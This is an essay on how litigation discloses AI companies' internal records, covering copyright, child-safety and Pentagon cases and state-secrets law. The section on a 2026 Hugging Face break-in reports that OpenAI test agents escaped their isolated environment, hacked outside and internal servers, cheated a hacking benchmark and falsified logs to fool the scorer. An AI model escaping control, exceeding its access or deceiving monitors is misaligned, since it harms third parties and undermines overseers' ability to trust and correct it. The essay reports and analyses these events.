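Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying their books to train its Claude models. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, meaning copying that the law allows without the owner's permission, but that Anthropic had no right to keep a permanent library of pirated books. The company agreed in August 2025 to settle for $1.5 billion, which a judge approved in an *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

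Settlements usually stop documents from becoming public, but this one didn't, because the lawyers had already attached many internal papers to their motions on fair use and whether the case could proceed as a class action. Those papers were in the court file, heavily redacted, and nobody had yet decided which redactions could stay.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, decided that on January 15, 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026) responded to secrecy requests from the two sides, not to a request from a newspaper or advocacy group. Both sides had at first asked to seal so much that the court refused every pending request but let them file narrower ones.

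Anthropic needed compelling reasons to hide most of this material, and Martínez-Olguín thought it had none for many passages. Some of the information was old, such as a memo from when the company's data team had four people. That was more than two years earlier, "in an industry that touts itself as flying at warp speed". Other passages were central to the dispute, such as a message about "dumping" pirated book files "by tonight", which was evidence of what the staff were thinking. She also suspected that some of the cuts in one research document only hid "points of embarrassment or points of weakness", and she wrote that Anthropic had wasted two chances to narrow its redactions of another document.

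She still let the company hide much, including prices, the exact number of books in particular datasets and most of the recipe for Claude 1, an early model. The public version of a table of that model's training data shows what share of the unique text came from each kind of source, but the only kinds it identifies are books and academic writing. She also allowed redactions to the authors' publishing contracts, which now show whether a payment was in the thousands or millions of dollars but not its leading digits.

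Martínez-Olguín also kept the papers from discovery disputes sealed, under the weaker "good cause" standard. She said she might reconsider if the settlement failed, but the court has since approved it, so those papers will probably remain secret. She told the lawyers to refile everything else by noon on January 21, and not in a single batch, so that interested authors would have "some shot at ever finding and reading them".

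Reporters found the documents within days. The Washington Post's *Inside an AI start-up's plan* drew on more than 4,000 pages from the case, including papers that had been public before January. It described Project Panama, in which Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars buying millions of books, cutting off their spines and scanning the pages. In a January 2023 document, one of the company's founders suggested that books would teach a model to write well instead of imitating "low quality internet speak". *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on Anthropic's Plan to Scan Every Book* (Hershberger, 2026) quotes an internal document about the project: "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this."

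Alsup had already described the buying and scanning in his June 2025 ruling and found it lawful. The newly public papers added the project's name, the size of Anthropic's ambitions and its wish for secrecy. A civilian agency would have found a project like this harder to hide, because the federal government publishes basic details of most of its contracts, though an intelligence agency could have classified those details.

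The research results may matter more than the scanning to people who want to know how companies build AI. Martínez-Olguín refused to hide a claim that math and science books improve a model's coding, or findings about how well models memorize text. The authors needed that evidence because it bore on what their books were worth to Anthropic and whether its models could reproduce them. A lawsuit can therefore make technical research public when the legal claim depends on it, though these findings were at least a year old and concerned models that Anthropic has since replaced.

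Music publishers suing Anthropic in a separate case had less success when they asked the court to unseal text that the company had extracted from pirate libraries, arguing that the databases were public anyway. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen refused in October 2025 because the publishers had offered "no reason" to weigh against Anthropic's confidentiality concerns, according to MLex's *Anthropic can keep shadow library text classified, US judge orders* (2025). She seems to have expected the publishers to justify disclosure, whereas Anthropic had to justify each redaction in the authors' case.

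### Why OpenAI deleted its pirated books

In New York, authors spent more than a year trying to find out why OpenAI had deleted two sets of pirated books. They won some of the arguments, but the public still doesn't know the reason.

Judge Sidney Stein's *Opinion & Order* (2026) recounts that an OpenAI employee downloaded books in 2018 from Library Genesis, a website that offers pirated copies. OpenAI turned the books into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, which it used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and deleted in mid-2022. The authors suing OpenAI suspect that the company knew it had broken the law. Proof of willful infringement can raise damages to $150,000 per book.

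OpenAI's lawyers first explained in March 2024 that the company had deleted the datasets "due to their non-use". In January 2025 Michael Trinh, one of its in-house lawyers, testified that legal counsel had taken part in the decision, and OpenAI's attorney told him not to say any more. In June the company tried to replace its earlier letters with versions that left out the explanation. By the end of July it was telling the authors that it did not believe it could disclose any reasons for the deletion without revealing legal advice.

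Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, first ruled on a Slack conversation about deleting the Library Genesis books. Its participants included two of OpenAI's research leaders, Bob McGrew and Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI had withheld all of it as privileged, but in October 2025 she ordered the company to give most of it to the authors, because most of the messages did not ask for legal advice and no lawyer had offered any. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion* quotes her on the only contribution from a lawyer, which was a new name for the channel. Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, had changed it from "excise-libgen" to "project-clear", and she ruled that a channel's name isn't privileged.

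On November 24 she went much further and ruled that OpenAI had lost its privilege even over messages in which staff consulted lawyers about the deletion. If every reason for the deletion was privileged, as OpenAI now insisted, it had already disclosed a privileged one by mentioning non-use. OpenAI had also kept changing its position. She also reasoned that a company that denies infringing willfully is claiming good faith, so the authors were entitled to check that claim against what OpenAI's lawyers had told it. She ordered OpenAI to produce the messages and let the authors question its in-house lawyers.

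Wang did reject the authors' most serious accusation, that OpenAI had used its lawyers to further or conceal a crime. She read a sample of the messages in private before deciding.

Stein, the judge in charge of the litigation, reversed her ruling on privilege on February 6, 2026. He wrote that "non-use" is a fact about the datasets and discloses nothing a lawyer said. In his view, OpenAI had been "inartful" and had wrongly stopped Trinh from answering questions about unprivileged facts, but it had always maintained that its communications with lawyers were privileged. OpenAI had also promised not to tell a jury that it believed it was acting legally, and Stein considered that different from denying willfulness, which the authors have to prove.

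Stein has the better argument on that last point. Under Wang's rule, almost any company accused of willful infringement would have to choose between hiding its lawyers' advice and contesting the accusation. But under his ruling, even a trial might not tell the public the reason for the deletion, because the authors can't read the advice and OpenAI has agreed not to present evidence of its beliefs about the law. To keep the advice secret, OpenAI gave up a defense that could have reduced damages to $200 per infringement. The law firm Sterne Kessler calls the decision a "roadmap" for other defendants, and some will probably follow it.

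OpenAI recovered copies of the two datasets and gave them to the authors, who say the copies are incomplete. The authors also learned who took part in the decision and when, and Wang's October order entitled them to the Slack messages.

The public got the judges' rulings, which give the sequence of events, the names of some employees and the two names of a Slack channel, but not the datasets or the conversation itself. Chat GPT Is Eating the World noted in November 2025 that very little was public about why OpenAI had deleted the books, and Stein's ruling did not change that.

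Wang's October ruling would help a plaintiff who wanted the hypothetical test report. If the testers had discussed the report in a channel that a company lawyer merely belonged to, the company would probably have to produce their messages. Messages asking the lawyer whether to delay the model would be much harder to get.

### Meta's AI companions

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 for failing to protect children from adults who harassed them on its platforms. The case later expanded to cover Meta's AI companions, chatbots that play characters and hold personal conversations. On January 26, 2026, shortly before a trial scheduled for February, internal messages about the companions became public in the state court's file.

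Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* reports that Mark Zuckerberg approved letting minors use Meta's AI companions although safety staff had warned that they were capable of sexual interactions. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes an employee who wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the managers in charge of generative AI had refused and said the decision was Zuckerberg's. Zuckerberg had, however, opposed letting the chatbots have "explicit" conversations with minors.

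Meta accused the state of "cherry picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". The accusation has some merit, because the state chose which messages to file, and the one about parental controls is an unnamed employee's account of what other people said Zuckerberg had decided. But Meta has the rest of the correspondence and could file any messages that would correct the picture. The week before, Meta had also suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters until it could finish building parental controls.

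Journalists had already reported much of the story. In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* wrote that Zuckerberg had wanted looser limits on the chatbots, which a Meta spokesperson disputed, and a leak that August exposed internal rules on what the chatbots could say to children. The lawsuit added evidence that staff had asked for a particular safeguard and someone senior had refused. If a federal agency had run the chatbots, it could probably have withheld that exchange from a FOIA requester as advice given before a decision.

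More such messages may become public through other states' lawsuits. At least eight states are suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children and gives adults dangerous advice, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. New Mexico's suit had been running for just over two years when the chatbot messages came out, so the public may have a long wait.

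### What OpenAI published about the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet.

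Six weeks later, the public could read two reports about the break-in. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) compares OpenAI's 37-page account with a 91-page study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. A lawsuit over the break-in would be of little use to the public unless it revealed information missing from these reports.

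OpenAI was fairly frank about the warnings it had missed:

- In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and decided they didn't need to stop it.
- On July 5, after the agents had overloaded an internal software server, staff found that the agents had taken administrator control of it.
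- OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it. OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.

The report also describes models that outsiders would not otherwise have known about. An unreleased research model did most of the hacking. It was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Another internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra, found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make itself an administrator of an OpenAI server. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported this. None of the AI lawsuits described so far has revealed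 as much about an unreleased model.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices and studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Around 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on the board, and 700 had joined the attack. In a post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the automated scorer accept their answers, partly by tampering with logs of their actions.

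This is the closest the public has come to reading something like the hypothetical test report. It explains how models deceived a test and includes excerpts from what they wrote. The company let outsiders publish it without being ordered to by a court.

But OpenAI set the terms of the outside study, limiting it mainly to July 7 through 13, although the trouble had begun in May and continued until July 19. OpenAI could also redact the study, though METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. By July 25 OpenAI had stopped running the research model, so the investigators could read the model's transcripts but not test it. Forlini adds that OpenAI's own report leaves out the instructions it gave the agents, any code, and the messages its staff had shown at a security conference earlier that month.

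OpenAI's disclosure was also not entirely voluntary, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to keep every record related to the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena two days before the reports came out. If a government project's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the company could still have announced the attack, but officials could have classified their own account of it.

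### What California could add

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, in state court in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its experimental models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed or ignored signs that they had escaped. It also alleges that the company broke its internal policies while assuring the public that it strictly controlled such tests.

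Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. He wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem and that the state was singling the company out. He described OpenAI's response to the incident as "extensive and transparent".

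The complaint has already revealed that OpenAI told the state's investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. If both counts use the same definition, outsiders know nothing about more than 50 of the incidents. State law restricts what investigators may reveal about a company's confidential business, so the total might have stayed secret if Bonta had not sued.

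His office had served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, and says the company responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. If the state's account is right, its subpoenas produced far less than METR obtained by invitation.

In a lawsuit, the state can ask a judge to compel better answers. It could demand the full list of incidents, the instructions given to the agents, and the internal policies that OpenAI allegedly broke. It could also get the messages exchanged by the staff who let the test continue on June 27 and by whoever approved the restart on July 7. OpenAI's report says the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate the importance of the message board in early July, but it doesn't name them. Lawyers could question those leaders under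 oath about what they knew.

Bonta's claim also fits the hypothetical test report better than any of the three claims imagined earlier. He alleges that OpenAI's models "attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior" and that the company misled the public about safety. An internal report that a model had deceived its testers would be directly relevant to both allegations. California's discovery rules are also broader than the federal ones.

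OpenAI has several ways to resist disclosure. Its report says it hired the security firm CrowdStrike and other experts to assist its outside lawyers, so it could argue that their findings are protected. Courts sometimes reject that argument. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without the threat of lawsuits. But a California judge would apply different rules.

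The company could also argue that details of how its agents escaped would help hackers. This is a good reason to keep unfixed weaknesses secret, but not to hide who decided to keep testing. The state might also settle in return for better safeguards, before it files any internal documents in court.

The lawsuit may also discourage other companies from publishing what they know. OpenAI had itself disclosed many of the facts in the complaint, including the missed warnings and the agents' takeover of its systems. A lawyer at another company could reasonably conclude that OpenAI would have been safer publishing a shorter report.

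### Which subjects came out

The table covers what these suits had made public by early December 2026.

| Subject | What became public | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anthropic's book scanning and part of Claude 1's data mix; the history of OpenAI's pirated datasets | Good |
| Child safety | Messages about Meta's AI companions and parental controls | Fair, but mostly one company |
| Security incidents | The number of incidents OpenAI reported to California | Thin |
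| Model capabilities | Anthropic's older findings on memorization and on which books improve a model | Nearly absent |
| Unreleased systems | Almost nothing beyond what OpenAI had published itself | Nearly absent |

A skeptic of discovery would have predicted roughly this pattern, and adding Musk's case would not change the last two rows. Authors own the books that companies copied, so they can sue over training data, and states have long sued companies that endanger children. Unreleased models are harder to sue over because they have no customers to mislead or injure and few people outside the company know they exist. California could sue over OpenAI's research model because the model's agents got out.

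## Lawsuits over government work

Suing a federal agency, or a company over its work for one, involves more obstacles than suing a company over its own business. The court may allow no discovery, and the government can withhold evidence as a state secret or claim immunity from the suit. Even so, a suit against the Pentagon made public some unusually recent correspondence about AI.

### Anthropic's claims

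In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic that it wanted to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick and attack targets by itself. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

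Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said no military contractor could do business with the company. The law he relied on lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of sensitive computer systems if an adversary might use that supplier for sabotage.

Anthropic sued on March 9 in the federal court for Northern California. It claimed that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its public statements, and had denied it due process by acting without notice. It also claimed that the President had exceeded his powers, that Hegseth's orders were arbitrary and unlawful, and that the other agencies had imposed a penalty no law authorized.

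Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's orders on March 26. The government appealed, but both sides later agreed to pause the appeal. In April, Lin refused to halt the suit while related cases went ahead in the appeals courts, according to Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al*. The government therefore still had to produce the file behind its decision.

### The administrative record

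The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets people challenge agency decisions in court. The agency certifies that its administrative record is complete, and the judge decides whether that record and the reasons the agency gave at the time support the decision.

Plaintiffs usually get no discovery, because the judge reviews only the material the agency had when it made its decision. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court held that when an agency has explained its decision in formal findings, a court needs strong evidence of bad faith before questioning officials about their reasoning. Agencies also tend to leave internal deliberations out of the record they give the court, and many courts allow this.

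Judges sometimes look further. When the Commerce Department planned to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, it said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights law. Several states and advocacy groups sued and complained that the file was incomplete. The government added more than 12,000 pages, which showed that Commerce officials had gone looking for an agency to make the request. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court concluded that the voting rights explanation seemed "contrived", though it had earlier blocked a deposition of the Commerce Secretary.

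Constitutional claims can also make more evidence available. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that judges in the western states typically permit discovery on constitutional claims that differ meaningfully from the administrative claims.

### What the Pentagon's file contained

The government publicly filed its entire record in Anthropic's case. The first 46 pages or so are emails between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations.

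The Next Web (2026) quoted the emails on July 3, after Gizmodo published them. Michael called Anthropic's limits "just not workable" and wrote that the Pentagon saw no distinction between offensive and defensive weapons. Amodei objected that US law permits domestic surveillance and that the Pentagon's draft contract seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

The emails in this case were sent between December 4, 2025, and March 4, 2026, and the public could read them within four months of the last one. By contrast, most of Musk's evidence was years old when it came out. A FOIA requester might eventually have obtained the emails in this case, though the Pentagon could have tried to withhold the contract terms under Exemption 4.

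The file also included messages from inside other agencies, such as an instruction to State Department staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Pentagon's own reasoning filled only four pages, in a memo Michael wrote on March 2, the first business day after Hegseth's announcement. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation.

Michael then had to defend that claim under oath in the lawsuit. On March 17 he stated that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second statement a week later, after Anthropic had disputed this, he discussed only the risk from future versions of the model.

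Some of the best evidence came from Anthropic. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government left this email out of its file, but Anthropic had a copy, and Lin accepted it as further evidence that the security rationale was a pretext.

Anthropic also supplied the technical explanation of how the military uses Claude. An executive stated that once the Pentagon installs a model, the company can't change it, shut it off or see what users ask it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. Lin found the government's file "entirely silent" on the relevant features of the technology, including those tests, so it contained nothing like the invented report on a deceptive model.

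What the file left out was therefore a bigger problem than sealing. For example, Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin's order names neither the executive nor the operation, and she wrote that the file didn't show what the executive was worried about.

### Two courts disagree

Both sides asked Lin to decide the case without a trial, so neither Hegseth nor Michael had to answer questions in open court. At a July hearing, Lin said the record had "gotten worse for the government" after the release that included the emails, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026).

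The judge's 59-page ruling of August 27 found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and broken the supply chain law. She rejected the claim that the President had exceeded his powers, and she ruled in favor of some agencies that had taken no final action. The Justice Department did not immediately reply when FedScoop asked whether it would appeal, and no appeal was publicly known by early December.

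But the Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, from 2018, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can hear challenges to designations under that law. An appeals court has no discovery stage, so the judges work from the agency's file and the papers the two sides submit.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation on September 25 by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk, partly because restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. It also found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not over Anthropic's opinions on regulating AI. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,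 thought the court would probably agree. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Anthropic had standing in both cases because it expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue. It also had its own copies of the emails because it was a separate company negotiating with the Pentagon. If Claude's developers had been a Pentagon office, Exemption 5 could have allowed the Pentagon to withhold records of the argument between Amodei and Michael, and Amodei could hardly have sued his own employer over it.

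### The state secrets privilege

The government defended its treatment of Anthropic with documents it was willing to publish. When it doesn't want to publish evidence, it can invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep that evidence out of a lawsuit on the grounds that disclosure would endanger national security.

The leading case began with a plane crash. In October 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment crashed near Waycross, Georgia, and nine people died. The widows of three civilians on board sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused to show it even to the judge, who then treated its negligence as proven and awarded the widows $225,000. The Supreme Court overturned that judgment in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) and set out the procedure that courts still use:

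1. The government must claim the privilege. A private company can neither claim it nor waive it, so the government has to step in if someone sues its contractor.
2. The head of the department that controls the information must make the claim formally, after considering the matter personally.
3. The judge decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would expose military matters that should stay secret. Officials explain the danger in sworn statements, some of which only the judge may read. The more the plaintiff needs the evidence, the harder the judge should look at the claim. The judge may read the evidence in private, but shouldn't insist on it if the statements are convincing enough.
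4. If the claim succeeds, nobody can use the evidence, however badly the plaintiff needs it.

A case can continue even when the plaintiffs can't get a particular document. The Supreme Court sent the widows' case back so they could try to prove negligence in other ways, such as by questioning the surviving crew, and they settled for $170,000.

Courts dismiss the whole case if the plaintiff can't prove it without the secret evidence, or if the defendant needs that evidence for a valid defense. They may also dismiss it if secret and public facts are so entangled that any trial would risk exposing the secrets. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), five men accused a Boeing subsidiary of planning the flights on which the CIA took them to be tortured. The Ninth Circuit voted six to five to end the case before any discovery, although much about the CIA program was already public. An older rule,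 from an 1876 case about a Civil War spy's pay, bars suits that depend on a secret espionage agreement.

The state secrets privilege can do more damage to public knowledge than a FOIA exemption. An agency that wins under Exemption 1 keeps the classified information requested, but a successful state secrets claim can end the lawsuit, and with it any chance of obtaining the company's unclassified emails.

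### What the accident report said

The Air Force later declassified the report on the B-29. Judith Loether, whose father had died in the crash, found it through the internet in 2000. The report showed that the Air Force had failed to fit heat shields meant to prevent engine fires and that nobody had properly briefed the civilians on how to escape, which were the facts the widows had needed. It contained no technical description of the secret equipment.

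The families tried to reopen the case, arguing that the Air Force had deceived the courts. A federal appeals court refused in 2005. It reasoned that officials might honestly have meant to protect details of the B-29 itself, which an adversary could have combined with other information.

That is possible, since the B-29 was an important bomber in 1950. But neither the trial judge nor the Supreme Court had read the report, so no judge had considered whether the Air Force could release the passages on heat shields and safety briefings separately. The same problem could arise with the hypothetical test report from a government AI project. Officials might have a good reason to protect the training method but use that reason to withhold the finding that the model deceived people.

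### Two rulings from 2022

In March 2022 the Supreme Court strengthened the state secrets privilege twice in two days. In *United States v. Zubaydah*, a Guantánamo Bay prisoner whom the CIA had tortured wanted evidence from two psychologists, both former CIA contractors, for Polish prosecutors investigating a secret CIA prison in their country. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the prison existed, but the Supreme Court let the US government refuse to confirm or deny it. It also held that the contractors couldn't confirm the prison's existence, because their word would amount to confirmation by the CIA, and ordered the request dismissed.

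The reasoning would apply easily to AI contractors. Even if newspapers had reported that a company was building a model for the NSA, the government could object to an engineer confirming it in a deposition.

In the second case, *FBI v. Fazaga*, three Muslim men said the FBI had sent an informant into Southern California mosques to spy on people because of their religion. A surveillance law lets judges examine some secret records in private to decide whether surveillance was legal. The Ninth Circuit had ruled that this procedure replaced the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, though it didn't decide whether the privilege justified dismissing the men's claims. If Congress wants judges to review secret AI records instead of dismissing cases, it should probably say so explicitly.

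### AT&T and the NSA

The best parallel for lawsuits over a private AI developer's government work is the litigation over AT&T's help with NSA surveillance. In January 2006 AT&T customers filed *Hepting v. AT&T*, claiming that the company had illegally given the agency access to their communications. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, provided documents about a secret room in a San Francisco building where equipment copied internet traffic.

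The government intervened and asked Judge Vaughn Walker to dismiss the case to protect state secrets. He refused in July 2006, largely because the President and AT&T had already said so much in public that the general subject was no longer secret. The government and AT&T appealed.

Congress passed a law in July 2008 that gave the phone companies retroactive immunity. A judge had to dismiss a suit if the Attorney General certified, with enough evidence, either that the company had acted on certain official assurances that the program was lawful or that it hadn't helped at all. The judge couldn't say publicly which of these the certification relied on. Walker dismissed *Hepting* in 2009 without ruling publicly on whether AT&T had done what the customers claimed.

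Both the customers and the companies had reasonable complaints. A phone company can't easily check the government's written assurance that a program is lawful, and if companies that receive such assurances risk ruinous damages, they may refuse to help in a real emergency. Congress could have had the government pay any damages, which would have let the case continue. Instead, it chose immunity, which protected both AT&T's money and the program's secrecy.

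Carolyn Jewel and other AT&T customers sued the NSA in September 2008, in *Jewel v. NSA*. A judge threw out some of their claims in 2013 because the government had not agreed to be sued over them. He later read classified evidence that the customers' lawyers could not see, and ruled against them in 2019 because proving that the NSA had collected their own communications would expose state secrets. The case ended in June 2022, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

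By then, the public knew a great deal about NSA surveillance, but mainly from Klein, from the documents that the contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, and from what officials declassified afterward. The lawsuit contributed some sworn statements, which officials had filed in secret to defend the privilege and declassified in December 2013. The customers never got most of the evidence they wanted.

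### A private developer with some classified contracts

Anthropic was in roughly this position before its dispute with the Pentagon. It had a large commercial business, a Top Secret facility clearance and a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

If such a company wrote the invented test report about its commercial model, a plaintiff with a relevant claim could still get the report through ordinary discovery. Discovery wouldn't reach the files on the classified contracts, because the company couldn't legally give classified papers to lawyers without clearances, and the government could step in to claim the privilege.

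Military and commercial work may be hard to separate, because a company may base its military model on its commercial one. The government could argue that a report on how the commercial model deceives testers would show an adversary how to exploit the military version. That argument would be stronger for withholding details of the training method than for withholding the fact that the model lied. A judge could order the company to produce the report without the sensitive passages.

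### A developer working mainly for the government

A plaintiff could still sue this company, but discovery might stop before the company produced any documents. The government could intervene at the start, as it did in *Hepting*, and ask the judge to dismiss the case because almost every relevant fact was secret.

Government contractors also have defenses that other companies lack. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a company is generally not liable for a flawed design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the company warned the government about dangers it knew of but the government didn't. A report that the model had deceived its testers would be important evidence of whether the company had given that warning. But if the government withheld the report as a state secret, the company could argue that it had lost the evidence for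 a valid defense, and the judge might have to dismiss the case.

The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, offers another defense because it protects companies from liability for actions that result from obeying an order under it. If the government had used the act to order Anthropic to remove its restrictions and the military's use of Claude had then harmed someone, Anthropic could have tried to use this protection against a claim for damages.

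Lawsuits against contractors still sometimes reveal information. The two psychologists in *Zubaydah* had earlier given depositions in a suit by former CIA prisoners, and the government had declassified records for it. That suit settled in 2017, shortly before trial. The government had already published a good deal about the interrogation program, and it objected to particular questions and documents instead of asking the judge to dismiss the whole case. A lawsuit would be more likely to reveal an AI contractor's secrets if officials had already acknowledged the project.

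### A government AI project

Many suits against a government AI project would fail before discovery began because of sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the government without its consent. Congress has consented to some kinds of suit, but these are a poor match for the claims that have revealed the most about AI companies.

A government project would have no shareholders to sue it for fraud. California couldn't seek penalties from it under state consumer law, as it is doing with OpenAI. State courts also generally can't enforce subpoenas against federal agencies.

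A federal law would still let authors seek compensation from the government for copied books, in the Court of Federal Claims. The law also applies when a contractor copies a work for the government with its authorization. Authors investigated why OpenAI had deleted its pirated datasets because they could get higher damages for willful infringement. This law doesn't provide those higher damages, so authors' lawyers would have much less reason to ask what officials were thinking.

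Someone injured by the model could sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, as the widows in *Reynolds* did. That law allows ordinary discovery, but it excludes claims for misrepresentation and claims over officials' policy judgments, even bad ones. If managers released a deceptive model because they thought the military needed it urgently, a judge would probably call that a policy judgment and dismiss the case.

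The plaintiff would have a better chance if staff had broken a mandatory rule, because breaking one isn't a policy judgment. Suppose a federal project's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face after staff ignored a binding order to disconnect the agents from the internet. Hugging Face could argue that the exclusion didn't apply and demand the incident reports. Officials could then claim that the reports were state secrets.

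A person or company harmed by one of the project's formal decisions could also challenge it under the Administrative Procedure Act. The file on that decision might include the invented report if officials had considered it, though they might leave out the testers' recommendation as internal advice. If nobody had standing to challenge the decision, a court would have no reason to ask for the file.

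## Older secrets and how they came out

The US government does not yet build frontier AI models, so nobody knows how long a government AI project could keep its secrets. Past secrets about nuclear weapons programs and recent wars offer a rough guide. For companies, the closest comparison is the cigarette industry, which hid research on lung cancer for about as long as the government hid its radiation experiments on people.

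### The Manhattan Project and its patients

The Manhattan Project employed well over 100,000 people to build the first atomic bombs, and most of them did not know what they were making. President Truman announced the project on August 6, 1945, the day the United States bombed Hiroshima. Less than a week later, the Army published a technical history by the physicist Henry Smyth, partly to show the project's scientists what they were free to discuss. Soviet spies already knew much more than the history revealed. The government disclosed the project because it had used the bomb, and it decided how much to tell.

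Smyth did not mention that the project's doctors had begun injecting hospital patients with plutonium to find out how much of it the body retained. Government-funded doctors injected 18 people between 1945 and 1947, apparently without their full consent. In April 1947 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over nuclear weapons work from the Army, told staff to classify papers about human experiments that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. It was reasonable to hide weapon designs, which the law still protects as Restricted Data. The same system also hid the injections, which had much less to do with national security.

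### Who revealed the radiation experiments

The public could have learned about the injections long before it did, but two early disclosures drew little attention. *Radiation Redux* (Puchalla, 1994) notes that a newsletter reported the injections in 1976. Ten years later, congressional subcommittee staff described three decades of radiation experiments on hundreds of people, whom they called "nuclear calibration devices".

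In July 1987, Eileen Welsome, a new reporter at the *Albuquerque Tribune*, noticed a footnote on plutonium experiments while reading declassified papers about radioactive waste dumps. Her editor reminded her that he had hired her to cover neighborhoods, according to High Country News' *Tiny reporter at a small paper writes a big story*. But she kept working on the story, and the *Tribune* filed FOIA requests with the Energy Department.

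The Texas Observer (1994) reports that Welsome's newspaper made its requests much more specific from July 1992. It asked for individual letters by date and correspondent, so that officials could not call the requests ambiguous. This worked only because Welsome had already found out that the letters existed. The department did not release the patients' medical records until March 1994, four months after her series appeared, and it blacked out their names. By combining the records with her own reporting, Welsome identified all but three of the 18 patients, according to The Texas Observer.

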